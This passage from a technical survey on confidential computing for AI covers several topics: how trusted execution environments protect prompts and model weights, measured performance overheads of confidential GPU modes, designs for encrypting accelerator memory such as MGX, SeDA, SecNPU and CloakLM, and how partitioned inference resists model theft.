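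Prompts can also leak after the TEE decrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want data owners to be able to check that the software doesn't save, copy or log prompts where someone could read them later. They also count retrieved documents, cached prompts and data from connected tools as confidential. If a model sends a patient's symptoms to an outside search engine, the search company can read them, even if the channel fully protected the original prompt.

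### Separating users inside one VM

In ordinary confidential inference, one program inside the VM handles every user's prompts in plaintext. A bug could show one user's prompt to another, and a model provider that wrote the program could add hidden code that collects prompts. Giving each user a separate copy of the model would prevent this, but a 13-billion-parameter model takes 26 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so an 80 GB H100 can hold only three copies.

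Petridish, the system Li, Gim and Zhong (2024) describe in *Confidential Prompting*, shares one copy of the weights among users but keeps each user's prompt in a separate process. That process computes the prompt's KV cache and does not share it. A service process, which runs the provider's software, then generates the replies for all users together.

To generate a token, the service process needs to know how the new token relates to the prompt. At each layer it sends a query to the user's process, which returns a weighted average of the values in its cache. The service process computes a similar average for the reply so far and combines the two, using the total weight of each part:

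combined = (prompt weight × prompt average + reply weight × reply average) / (prompt weight + reply weight)

Suppose the prompt has two tokens with weights 1 and 2 and values 4 and 1, and the reply has one token with weight 1 and value 6. The prompt average is (1 × 4 + 2 × 1) / 3 = 2, and the reply average is 6. Combining them gives (3 × 2 + 1 × 6) / 4 = 3. An ordinary model would average all three tokens at once and get the same answer, (4 + 2 + 6) / 4 = 3, so the split doesn't change the output.

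The users' processes need to read the weights to handle prompts, which creates a risk for the model owner. Petridish gives these processes read-only access to the weights and blocks them from the network. A small program called the Process Controller passes messages in and out. Users and the model provider have to trust that program, the operating system and the GPU driver, all of which are open source. The provider's inference software can stay secret.

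In tests on an H100 in confidential mode, Petridish had one-fifth the latency of separate copies of the model. It was still much slower than ordinary inference, because the processes exchange data at every layer through the encrypted link to the processor. Turning confidential mode off cut latency to about a third.

Petridish hides prompts, but not replies, from the service process. Li and colleagues cite evidence that attackers are poor at recovering real prompts from replies. However, a reply can itself expose sensitive facts, as when a user asks for a summary of a medical record. The design also assumes that the provider may try to learn the prompt but follows the protocol. A dishonest provider could make the model repeat the prompt in its reply, or choose queries that reveal more of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the user's process could check for unusual attention patterns, but they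 leave that defence to other tools.

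## What protecting the whole machine costs

A model owner who runs everything in a confidential VM and a confidential GPU doesn't have to decide which weights or prompts matter most, but the model may run more slowly. Published losses in speed range from nothing measurable to 88%, depending mostly on the software and on how often data crosses the link between processor and GPU.

### Eight B200s with and without protection

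Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, using the same disks and model files. Between runs they changed only the GPU's confidential mode and the VM's Intel TDX protection, turning both on or both off.

| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Under 1% of throughput |
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | 1.5% of throughput |
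| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% of throughput |
| One GPU, untuned software | 34–39% of throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit | 10–13% more time per step |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, a confidential-computing vendor that benefits from low figures. They did not test security, and they did not time attestation or VM startup.

Other companies with a stake in the technology have published similar results. NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0–7.5% for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300s. The average across its fourteen test settings was about 96% of normal performance, and only two settings reached the 98% that NVIDIA advertises. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) tested B300s for Tinfoil, which runs a private inference service. Protection added as little as 1% to the time between tokens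 with a tuned inference engine, but with an untuned one it added about 30% on a busy server and more than 100% on a quiet one.

### A fixed charge for every command

Most of the processor's commands to the GPU launch a small program called a kernel. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting the command channel added about 12 microseconds (µs) to each launch, raising the time from 3.45 to 15.7 µs.

To see how the charge adds up, they wrote a program that imitates decoding, the phase in which a model produces its reply one token at a time. It handles eight requests together and needs about 181 launches for each step:

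181 × 12 µs = 2,172 µs, or about 2.2 milliseconds (ms)

The measured step time rose by 3.7 ms, from 2.64 to 6.36 ms. An extra 12 µs per launch explains only about 60% of that increase, and explaining all of it would require an extra 20 µs per launch. Asad and Grunseid's claim that the experiment establishes "the full mechanism" is therefore too strong. However, they treat 12 µs as a minimum, and they measured about 31 µs per launch when all eight GPUs were in one confidential group.

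The remedy is a CUDA graph, a recording of the whole sequence of launches. The processor sends the recording to the GPU in advance and replays it with a single command, so the launch overhead occurs about once per step instead of 181 times. A step captured entirely in one graph took 2.50 ms without protection and 2.59 ms with it. The slowdown fell from 2.41 times to 1.04 times, although the GPU was doing the same arithmetic.

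Real inference servers don't reduce launches this far. vLLM, a widely used open-source server, breaks its graph at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 launches per step. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model and eight requests at a time, its throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. That is an extra 2.3 ms per step, close to the 2.2 ms expected from 185 launches at 12 µs each. A larger batch makes each step longer but doesn't add launches, so Asad and Grunseid expect the throughput loss to fall towards 15% on a busy server.

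### Copies that leave the GPU idle

After each step, the server copies the new tokens back from the GPU. Normally the processor requests the copy and immediately starts preparing the next step. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the staging buffer and the processor has to wait for it to finish, which leaves the GPU idle.

This delay caused the 34–39% losses in the table. Asad and Grunseid measured them with an 8-billion-parameter model on SGLang, another popular inference server. At the highest load, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and its power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts.

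The solution is to give the copy to a separate thread, which waits while the main thread continues with the next step. With this change and some related patches, a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 lost less than 1% at every load tested. In ten further tests with different prompt and reply lengths, the largest loss was 6.5%.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found a similar problem in vLLM on a B300. With 128 requests at a time, confidential mode lengthened each step from 21.5 to 30.2 ms. About 185 launches at 12 µs each would explain only a quarter of the increase. They traced the slowdown to six small copies per step, each taking 1.36 ms longer than usual, or 8.1 ms in total. These copies hold very little data, so most of the extra time is probably spent waiting. Launches may matter more on a quiet server and blocked copies on a busy one, though the two teams used different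 GPUs and models.

vLLM has a setting that stops it from trying to overlap copies with other work. Using it raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second. Yin and Wang put the remaining cost at about 1%, but they were comparing this with an unprotected server that also had overlap turned off. An unprotected server with its normal settings managed 4,522, so the owner would still lose 9%. Moving the copies to a separate thread, as in SGLang, left a gap of 8.3% at 512 requests. Most of these B300 figures come from single runs, and Yin and Wang have since returned the hardware.

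### Traffic between GPUs

Blackwell also encrypts the traffic between GPUs that share a model. Asad and Grunseid measured 10–18% less bandwidth between B200s with this encryption on. Small messages slowed down more, from 3.7 µs to 14.5 µs.

The effect on users depends on how much of the time the GPUs spend exchanging data. Under tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across the GPUs, they exchange a lot of data while reading the prompt, because they process all its tokens together, and much less while writing the reply. Long replies therefore dilute the cost. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, the loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token replies to 1.1% for 2,048-token ones. (Repeated runs of the longer test gave 2.8% and 3.6%.)

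The headline figure of 1–3% thus assumes fairly long replies. A service that writes one-paragraph summaries should plan for something closer to 14%.

Using fewer GPUs also helps. The 229-billion-parameter model needs only four B200s, and running it on four instead of eight halved the overhead of protection while keeping 94% of the throughput. The other four GPUs added little throughput because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 6 billion of its parameters for each token.

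Verma and Drean doubt that encryption is the main cause of the delay between GPUs. On B300s, each exchange took 10–15 µs longer in confidential mode, whatever its size. On Hopper H200s, which send this traffic in plaintext, each exchange still took 9–13 µs longer. They suspect bookkeeping in the GPU's firmware but couldn't check because the firmware is closed. The small-message delay that Asad and Grunseid attribute to encryption, about 11 µs, fits this explanation just as well.

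If Verma and Drean are right, Hopper gains little speed by leaving the traffic exposed. Large transfers kept 94% of their normal bandwidth on Hopper and 89% on Blackwell.

Training requires heavy communication at every step, and tuning the software has not removed the slowdown. The 10–13% overhead that Asad and Grunseid report is for 16-bit training. Their 8-bit run slowed more, taking 24% longer with protection on, because the arithmetic finishes sooner while the traffic stays the same. Verma and Drean, using different training software, lost 18–32% of throughput. Their worst results came from LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that does less arithmetic per step because it trains only a small set of added weights. For Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s, throughput fell 30% with LoRA and 21% when they trained all the weights.

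### Loading the weights

During normal serving the weights cross the encrypted link only once, when the service starts. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s into each GPU, because a single processor core does the encryption for each one. For the 405 GB of Llama 3.1 405B:

405 GB / 10 GB/s = about 40 seconds, filling one GPU after another

405 GB / (8 × 10 GB/s) = about 5 seconds, filling all eight at once

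The second figure requires storage that can supply 80 GB/s, far more than one disk delivers. Without protection, a single link at 51.6 GB/s would take about 8 seconds. In another test in the same paper, the protected link reached only 3.5 GB/s, which would lengthen the 40 seconds to almost two minutes.

Yin and Wang found that the 10 GB/s limit applies to each CUDA context, the session that a program opens with the GPU, rather than to the whole GPU. One context reached 11 GB/s on a B300, and many contexts together reached 34 GB/s.

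Ordinary loading software may be much slower than this. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load the 59 GiB of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, or about 0.2 GB/s, while a loader that opened eight contexts in advance took 8.4 seconds. At the default loader's rate, Llama 3.1 405B would take half an hour. Yin and Wang describe the difference between the loaders as a 34-fold slowdown under confidential computing, but they ran all the loading tests with confidential mode on, so their figures don't show how long an unprotected server would have taken.

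### PipeLLM and models that don't fit

If a model is too big for GPU memory, the server can keep some layers in the processor's memory and copy them over whenever the GPU needs them, but each copy repeats the loading delay. In *PipeLLM*, Tan, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran OPT-66B, an older Meta model that needs 132 GB, on an H100 with 80 GB. Turning on confidential mode cut throughput by up to 88.2%, because encryption limited the link between the processor and the GPU to about 6 GB/s instead of 64.

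The PipeLLM system hides the encryption time by encrypting each layer while the GPU is still processing the previous one. It can predict which layer the GPU will need next because a model uses its layers in a fixed order.

The hard part is the replay counter, which makes the GPU accept messages only in numerical order. Suppose PipeLLM has encrypted layers A, B and C as messages 1, 2 and 3, but the server requests A and then C. The GPU would reject message 3 right after message 1, so PipeLLM sends a one-byte dummy as message 2, then C as message 3, and discards its encrypted copy of B. It also blocks programs from silently changing a layer it has already encrypted, so the GPU never receives an outdated version.

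PipeLLM reduced the loss to less than 19.6%. When the server was swapping the KV cache instead of weights, the loss fell from 33–53% to 5–14%. Accurate predictions were not essential. In one test, PipeLLM lost only another 8.3% when it predicted the wrong order every time, because encryption still overlapped with the GPU's work.

The dummy messages create a new side channel. The host can see them and infer that the server is swapping and how often the predictions fail. Tan and colleagues don't know whether an attacker could use this.

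For current GPUs, Tan and colleagues reject the simpler idea of encrypting each layer once and sending the same ciphertext every time, because an observer could recognise the repeats and an attacker might replay old data. They suggest that future GPUs could support this reuse safely.

### Earlier results on Hopper

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) reported the first measurements on Hopper GPUs in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. They tested three models with one request at a time. Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.9% of its speed on an H100 and 8.8% on an H200. The 70B version showed no measurable slowdown on the H100, and they concluded that protection barely slows large models.

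The 70B result is weaker evidence of low overhead than it looks. The model was compressed to 4 bits per weight, or about 35 GB, and produced only 2.5 tokens a second. The H100 used in the test can read 3.9 TB a second, enough to read all the weights about 110 times. When each token takes 400 ms, a fixed delay of a few milliseconds would hardly show.

More recent tests on the same chip were less favourable. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested a rented Google Cloud machine with requests sent at a fixed rate. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 15% for Mistral 7B and 17% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. (The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by throughput in confidential mode instead of normal mode.) The larger model lost more, which seems to contradict the earlier finding, but it is a mixture-of-experts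 model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. It therefore probably does less arithmetic than the 7B model, which leaves less time to hide the fixed overhead.

With protection, the Qwen model also reached its limit sooner, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 15–25% spare capacity and then testing each model under heavy load. An operator who tests only under light load could easily buy too few GPUs.

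Overhead percentages measured on Hopper GPUs are a poor guide to newer ones, because the GPUs have become much faster while the encrypted link has not. Yin and Wang found that the same kind of workload lost about 10% of its performance on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. The next generation, Rubin, could widen the gap again. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models" but gives no measurements.

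### Processors as a cheaper option

A small model can run entirely on a CPU, which avoids the link to a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama 2 this way on Intel servers. On a single CPU, SGX added 5–6% overhead and TDX added 6–11%. The researchers attribute much of this overhead to memory encryption. H100 GPUs avoid that part because they leave their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unencrypted.

Spreading the work over two processors raised TDX's overhead to 12–24% and SGX's to as much as 230%, mainly because neither reliably places data in the memory nearest to the processor that needs it. The 70B model was too large for one processor's memory, and on two it was slower than 200 ms per token, which is roughly the speed at which people read.

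Chrapek and colleagues also compared prices, using Google Cloud's rates for spare capacity. For the 7B model with few simultaneous requests, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential CPU. The costs were equal at 128 simultaneous requests, and longer prompts also made the GPU more competitive. Intel supplied hardware and some of the funding for this work, but the result makes sense because a GPU that serves one user at a time leaves most of its expensive computing power unused. A clinic running a small model for a few doctors might save money with a CPU, but a company serving Llama 3.1 405B to the public could not.

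### How much could selective protection save?

Many older designs put only part of a model in a TEE, and Chrapek and colleagues note that the designers justified this by saying TEEs were slow. That argument is now much weaker for ordinary inference. If full protection adds 3% overhead, partial protection can save at most that 3%, and it exposes whatever stays outside the TEE.

Splitting a model between a TEE and an untrusted GPU can also be slower, because it sends more data across the boundary, where the overhead arises. Tan and colleagues put the slowdown from Soter, a design that keeps some layers on the processor, at 2 to 15 times for language models.

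The performance case is stronger where a large slowdown remains after tuning, as in training, in short replies from models split across many GPUs, and in models too big for GPU memory. It may also be stronger for models that span several servers, since Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s between servers with confidential GPUs, compared with 40 GB/s normally. An owner of older GPUs such as the A100, which have no confidential mode, can't get full protection without replacing them.

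The low figures probably also depend on HBM being unencrypted. Yin and Wang, who assume this is true of Blackwell, measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The benchmarks therefore show the overhead of encrypting the links around a GPU. Encrypting HBM too would require hardware that can decrypt several terabytes a second, and leaving some of that memory unencrypted could then save far more than 3%.

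## Choosing the unit of encryption in accelerator memory

Encrypting an accelerator's memory is harder than encrypting a processor's memory because inference reads so much of it. To generate one token for each request in a batch, a server running Llama 3.1 405B must read about 405 GB of weights. Eight H100s can read a combined 26.8 TB per second, so this step takes at least 15.1 ms. If every 64-byte block also had a 7-byte counter and a 7-byte authentication code, as in the first version of Intel's SGX, the minimum would rise to 18.4 ms.

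Gueron measured an average slowdown of 5.5% for that scheme on a processor, where caches serve most reads. A large model's weights don't fit in an accelerator's caches, so every step fetches them from memory again, along with any counters and codes.

Not everyone thinks HBM needs encryption. NVIDIA sees little physical threat to it, and so do Wang, Huang and colleagues in *SoK*, their 2026 survey of 51 TEE designs for accelerators.

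### Enough encryption engines

Encryption slows an accelerator down unless the encryption engines can process data as fast as the memory delivers it. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) simulated an old NVIDIA GPU, the GTX 480, with one engine in each of its six memory controllers. Each engine could process 8 GB/s, for a total of 48 GB/s, while the memory could deliver about 177 GB/s. Encrypting everything cut the speed of matrix multiplication by 45–54%.

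An H100 would need about 420 such engines to match its memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s. Zuo and colleagues estimate that each engine takes up over 1 mm², so together they would be as big as a large chip. More recently, Naskar (2026) estimates that an engine in *TESSERA*, a design for small devices such as phones, handles 22.4 GB/s in 0.04 mm². About 150 of those would match an H100's bandwidth, taking up 6 mm² and drawing about 13 watts at Naskar's figure of 0.5 picojoules per bit. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 already encrypts the traffic to its memory chips, which suggests that fast enough engines are practical.

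AES produces 16 bytes of pad at a time, so a 64-byte block needs four pads. To use fewer AES engines, *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes one pad per block and derives the others from it. Using the same pad four times would be dangerous because some values, such as zero, are very common in weights. An attacker could guess that the most frequent ciphertext in a block represents zero and work out the pad. SeDA therefore XORs the pad with a different secret key for each 16-byte piece, using keys that AES already generates internally.

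This fix also appears to have a weakness. If a block's pad is P and two of the keys are A and B, the corresponding pieces of the block are encrypted with P XOR A and P XOR B. These differ by A XOR B, which is the same in every block. An attacker who guessed the contents of one block could learn that difference and use it to compare the two pieces in every other block. Xuan and colleagues argue that the keys are secure, but that doesn't rule out this attack. A chipmaker should have cryptographers examine the method before using it.

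### What a larger unit saves

AES works on 16-byte blocks that the accelerator can decrypt separately, so encryption doesn't require large reads. But to check an authentication code, the accelerator needs all the data that the code covers. Larger units mean fewer codes to store and fetch, but more unnecessary reading when a program needs only a small part of a unit.

The table shows this trade-off for the 405 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 405B, with one 7-byte code per unit. In the last column, the program needs 128 bytes that begin at the start of a unit.

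| Unit | Extra data to read | Size of all codes | Data read to check 128 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-byte block | 10.9% | 44 GB | 128 bytes |
| 512-byte block | 1.4% | 5.5 GB | 512 bytes |
| 4 KB page | 0.17% | 0.7 GB | 4 KB |
| 1 MB tile | 0.0007% | 2.7 MB | 1 MB |
| 268 MB tensor | Almost none | 11 KB | 268 MB |
| Whole layer, about 3.2 GB | Almost none | 882 bytes | 3.2 GB |

A tensor is an array of numbers, such as one of a layer's weight matrices. A tile is a piece of a tensor small enough to fit in the accelerator's on-chip memory.

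With 512-byte units, the 15.1 ms step would take 15.3 ms. Larger units save little more time, but if the codes are few enough to fit on the chip, the accelerator doesn't have to fetch them.

Llama 3.1 405B uses all its weights for every token, so even very large units would cause little unnecessary reading. But the mixture-of-experts model that Asad and Grunseid tested uses only 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token. If one code covered that whole model, a server handling a single request would have to read about 38 times as much as it needed. Giving each expert its own code would avoid most of the unnecessary reading.

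Simulations by Xuan and colleagues show the effect of unnecessary reads. They tested a scheme with 8-byte codes and no stored counters on thirteen models, most of them small. With 64-byte units, the codes add 12.5% to memory traffic, and the accelerator ran 10.9% slower. With 512-byte units, the codes alone should add only 1.6%, but the accelerator still ran 4.3% slower. They attribute this to tiles that don't line up with the units. In image models, neighbouring tiles overlap, and one layer may divide its output differently from how the next layer reads it.

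Naskar makes the same argument against encrypting whole pages. Fetching a 4 KB page to get 128 bytes means reading 32 times as much data as needed, and for a 288-byte tile the factor is about 15. This is a fair objection to page-sized authentication codes, but Naskar applies it to AMD's SME and Intel's TME, which don't have to decrypt a whole page to read one cache line. The objection also matters less for large language models, since Naskar's figures show no penalty for tiles of 4 KB or more.

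The best unit also depends on the accelerator. Wang and colleagues explain that NPUs usually read neural networks in whole tiles or layers, so large units suit them. GPUs run more varied programs and access memory in pieces of many sizes, so designs for GPUs mix units. One design shares a counter across 128 KB segments that the program updates uniformly and keeps separate counters for other blocks. Another design treats read-only regions of 16 KB separately, which should suit weights because they don't change during inference.

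### One version number for all the weights

Papers on accelerator memory call a block's write counter its version number. A processor must store a version number for every block because an ordinary program can write anywhere at any time. An accelerator running a neural network follows a schedule, so it can often calculate the number instead of storing it.

Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, based a design on this idea, which appeared at a conference in 2022 as MGX. It keeps two counters on the chip, one for the number of models loaded and one for the number of inputs processed. Suppose the accelerator has loaded its third model and is processing input 200:

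- Every weight has version number 3. The accelerator decrypts a block of weights with a pad made from the key, the block's address and the number 3.
- The output of layer 5 has a version number made from 200 and 5. When layer 6 reads that output, the accelerator calculates the same number again.

All the weights can safely share a version number because the pad also depends on the address, so no two blocks get the same pad. The accelerator only has to avoid writing to the same address twice with the same version number. It can skip writes or make them in any order, so the method also works for models that skip some calculations depending on the input.

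For Llama 3.1 405B, one small counter on the chip would replace 44 GB of stored version numbers. The accelerator also wouldn't need an integrity tree, because the counter never leaves the chip.

The KV cache is less convenient because it grows with every token and the model keeps rereading the older parts. If the version number changed at each step, the accelerator would have to record which step produced each part of the cache. One number per request should be enough under MGX's rule, as long as the server writes each position only once. But a busy server reuses memory from finished requests, so it would also need a table showing which request is using each piece.

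In Llama 3.1 405B, each new token adds 4 KB per layer to the key-value cache, so a single authentication code for a layer's whole cache would change with every token. One solution is to build that code by XORing the codes of smaller blocks. The accelerator then only has to compute the new block's code and XOR it in.

### From GuardNN to SecNPU

Hua and colleagues also developed *GuardNN* (2020), another secure accelerator that generates version numbers on the chip. They built a prototype on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The prototype encrypted memory but didn't check for tampering, and the FPGA had no secure way to attest to its configuration. They used the prototype mainly to show that the design worked, and compared protection schemes in simulation.

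In the MGX evaluation, which simulated an accelerator for small image models, a scheme like that of the first SGX made inference 15% slower and training 24% slower, while MGX slowed both by less than 1%. This low figure depends on using one code per kilobyte of data. The 10.9% and 4.3% slowdowns in the SeDA tests came from MGX with units of 64 and 512 bytes.

TNPU (2022) also keeps version numbers on the chip and uses no integrity tree. Later designs mostly tried to reduce the overhead of the remaining authentication codes. Securator XORs the codes of all the blocks in a layer into a single code, but Xuan and colleagues criticise it for ignoring overlapping tiles, which causes repeated checks.

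SeDA chooses a block size to fit each model's tiles, then uses XOR to combine the blocks' authentication codes into one per layer, or one for all the weights. XOR gives the same result in any order, so an attacker could otherwise rearrange a layer's blocks without changing the layer's code. To prevent this, SeDA includes each block's position when it calculates the block's code. In simulation, SeDA added 0.12% to memory traffic on a server accelerator and slowed it by less than 1%.

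With such large units, the accelerator detects tampering late. SeDA can't check a layer's code until it has read the whole layer, and with one code for the model, it gets the result only at the end of the inference. A cautious service would have to hold back each token until the check had passed.

SeDA's tests included few language models. *SecNPU* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated ten, with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters. It addresses the need to make new pads and codes when weights move from the processor's memory to an NPU with its own memory. The processor protects 64-byte blocks, while the NPU works better with 512-byte units, and software may also rearrange the weights so that the NPU can read them in order. The old pads and codes no longer work after the move because they depend on addresses.

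SecNPU avoids this by keeping a table on the NPU that gives each block's original address. Software on the processor also combines the codes of eight 64-byte blocks into one 512-byte code before the transfer. The codes travel to the NPU while it processes the prompt, when memory has bandwidth to spare. The NPU checks them afterwards, so a user could receive a first token that the NPU computed from altered weights.

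SecNPU made inference 13.3% slower than on an unprotected NPU. Peng and colleagues report a 70.9% slowdown for a design modelled on TNPU, which sends its security checks to the processor. The comparison is probably unfair to TNPU because they simulated an NPU connected to the processor over PCIe. A survey by Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SecNPU, lists TNPU as a design for NPUs that share the processor's memory.

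### Tessera and other recent work

Tessera, Naskar's design, is also for chips in which the processor and the NPU share memory. Naskar copied every weight of three small models from an NVIDIA Jetson board using only administrator access, which shows why such chips need protection. With Tessera, the weights would stay encrypted in shared memory, and an engine would decrypt each 64-byte block on its way into the NPU's on-chip memory.

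The engine can calculate the pad while it waits for the data. On three test machines, calculating a pad took 4 to 17 nanoseconds and fetching data from memory took 39 to 72. Only the final XOR adds time, about 2 cycles for every 128, so Naskar puts the overhead at 1.6%.

Nobody has built Tessera, and its specification is incomplete. The published counter identifies a 64-byte block but not the four 16-byte pieces inside it, so a chipmaker would have to add each piece's position to the counter to avoid reusing pads. Tessera also has no authentication codes, so an attacker who can write to memory could change weights without detection. Naskar calls adding these codes the highest priority before production.

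*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) extends the SeDA approach with codes for blocks, tiles and layers. In simulation, the design was 12.3% faster and 87.6% more energy-efficient than earlier methods.

| Design | Detects tampering | Slowdown | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX, 1 KB per code | Yes | Under 1% | Simulation of four image models |
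| MGX, 512 bytes per code | Yes | 4.3% | Simulation by the SeDA team |
| TNPU | Yes | 70.9% | Simulation by the SecNPU team |
| SeDA | Yes | Under 1% | Simulation of thirteen models |
| SecNPU | Yes | 13.3% | Simulation of ten language models |
| Tessera | No | 1.6% | Projection from measured delays |

These percentages may not hold for a modern data-centre accelerator. The SeDA and SecNPU papers both simulate Google's first TPU, an early AI accelerator, with 20 GB/s of memory bandwidth. An H100 has about 170 times as much. Codes should take up a similar share of traffic for the same unit size, but the simulations don't show whether encryption engines could keep up with that bandwidth.

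### Encrypting half the weights

If the encryption engines are too slow, another option is to encrypt less. SEAL, designed by Zuo and colleagues, adds up the absolute values of the weights in each row of a layer and encrypts the rows with the largest totals. They chose to encrypt half the rows in most layers, but SEAL fully encrypts the first two convolutional layers, the last convolutional layer and the final layer.

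SEAL encrypts the inputs that each encrypted row of weights uses, as well as the row itself. If it encrypted only the weights, an attacker could calculate them from a layer's inputs and outputs. For example, if an input is 3 and the output is 12, the weight must be 4. When the input is encrypted too, the attacker may still learn that the product is 12, but it could come from 3 × 4 or 2 × 6.

An attacker who sees the products can still learn how the inputs compare. If the same hidden weight gives 12 for one input and 24 for another, the second input must be twice the first. In a real layer, the attacker would usually see only sums of many such products, which are much harder to separate.

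Zuo and colleagues tested what a thief could do with the weights SEAL leaves readable. The thief knew the structure of an image classifier, had 5,000 images, and could query the original model to label 40,000 more. The thief kept the readable weights and trained replacements for the rest. The original model was 94% accurate. A copy trained without any of the original's weights reached 75%, and a copy made when SEAL encrypted only 20% of the weights reached 80%. Once SEAL encrypted 40% or more, the readable weights gave the thief almost no advantage.

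A better attack might do more with those weights. The thief in this test kept them fixed, which Zuo and colleagues suggest may have interfered with training. In some tests of adversarial attacks, which use slightly altered images to fool a classifier, copies made with the leaked weights worked worse than copies made without them. A sensible thief would have ignored the weights in those cases or used them only as a starting point. The claim that the unencrypted weights have "no impact" on security is therefore too strong, even for these small models.

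In simulation, encrypting everything reduced the GPU's speed by 30–38%, while SEAL reduced it by 5–7%. Part of the gain came from storing each counter next to its data, which avoids separate reads. Most of the rest came from encrypting less data with slow encryption engines, so a chip with faster engines would gain less.

SEAL leaves half the weights in most layers readable, along with the corresponding activations. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 200 GB of exact weights. Zuo and colleagues assume that an attacker already knows the model's inputs and outputs. This is reasonable for a self-driving car's camera but not for a private chat, where readable activations could expose the user's prompt.

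### Rearranging the weights

CloakLM, built by Jain and colleagues, scrambles the layout of a model's weights in GPU memory rather than encrypting anything there. Inference software normally stores a model's layers in long, orderly stretches of memory, which helps a thief work out what a stolen copy contains. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their 2 MB pages around the GPU's memory. The inference software can still read the weights in their normal order because the GPU translates the addresses. CloakLM also fills the link to the processor with dummy traffic to slow down theft.

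CloakLM runs on real GPUs, unlike the encryption designs above. On NVIDIA L40S cards, shuffling the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and didn't measurably slow inference afterwards. The dummy traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. It also added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. At that rate, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take more than seven minutes longer.

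Jain and colleagues tried to rebuild models from copies of GPU memory, testing different page orders until the output was correct. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 GB of a model with the normal layout, but not even 64 MB with CloakLM.

Eight hours is a short test, since a thief with a copy of the memory could work on it for years. Every weight is still in plaintext, and the order within each page is unchanged. At 8 bits per weight, one page could hold 128 complete rows of a matrix that is 16,384 values wide. A thief might be able to use statistical patterns to work out which pages belong together, and this would be much faster than trying different page orders. Jain and colleagues say their goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy".

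CloakLM also relies on a trustworthy host operating system and hypervisor. It is meant to stop outsiders who get a raw copy of memory or tap the link, so it doesn't protect weights from an operator who controls the host and can look up where each page went. It doesn't hide prompts either, because it rearranges only the weights.

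## Choosing which weights to protect

SEAL chooses which weights to encrypt based on their size. Other designs try to measure how much each part of a model would help a thief, then run only the most sensitive parts inside a TEE. The rest runs on an ordinary accelerator, where the operator can read it. Engineers developed this approach, called partitioned inference, mainly for phones and other small devices. On a phone, the operator is the phone's owner, who might copy an app maker's model out of memory.

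### The argument for partitioning

The original reason was speed. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, cite slowdowns of up to 50 times for running a whole neural network in a processor's TEE, and put the TEE's computing speed at about a thirtieth of a GPU's. Suppose a model takes 1 second on the GPU. It would take 30 seconds in the TEE, but with only 5% of the work inside:

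0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.45 seconds

Protecting only a few tensors is worthwhile if they hold most of what makes the model valuable. That is plausible for a model fine-tuned from a public one, because only the difference between the two is secret. But the owner also has to identify the right tensors, and a thief who has the rest must not be able to replace the missing ones by retraining or by copying weights from public models.

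Data must also move quickly between the enclave and the GPU, which the calculation above ignores. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) timed one block of BERT, a small language model, split between the two. With one published scheme, the block took 923 ms, including 6 ms for the GPU's arithmetic and 850 ms for transfers and the enclave's corrections to the GPU's results. The enclave ran Python, so a production system should be faster, but it would have to reduce a large overhead.

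### Measuring what a thief gains

Researchers usually measure sensitivity by simulating an attempt to steal the model. They take a public model with the same architecture, copy in the exposed weights, and train this rebuilt model on answers from the protected one. The number of queries is typically less than 1% of the size of the original training set. The rebuilt model's accuracy is called the model-stealing accuracy.

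Two reference points give this number a meaning. If the TEE shields the whole model, the thief has only the public model and the answers. If nothing is shielded, the thief has every weight. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, on a small image classifier called ResNet18, the query-only copy was 19.9% accurate and the fully exposed one 95.9%. When the TEE shielded only the last layer, the copy reached 87.6%, so the thief closed 89% of the gap:

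(87.6 − 19.9) / (95.9 − 19.9) = 0.89

Most papers instead divide the thief's accuracy by the query-only accuracy, which makes their results hard to compare. Complete theft scores 4.28 on average in the tests by Zhang and colleagues but 1.46 in those by Zhou and colleagues, whose query-only copies were much better. A score of 1.4 could therefore mean strong protection in Zhang's tests but almost none in Zhou's.

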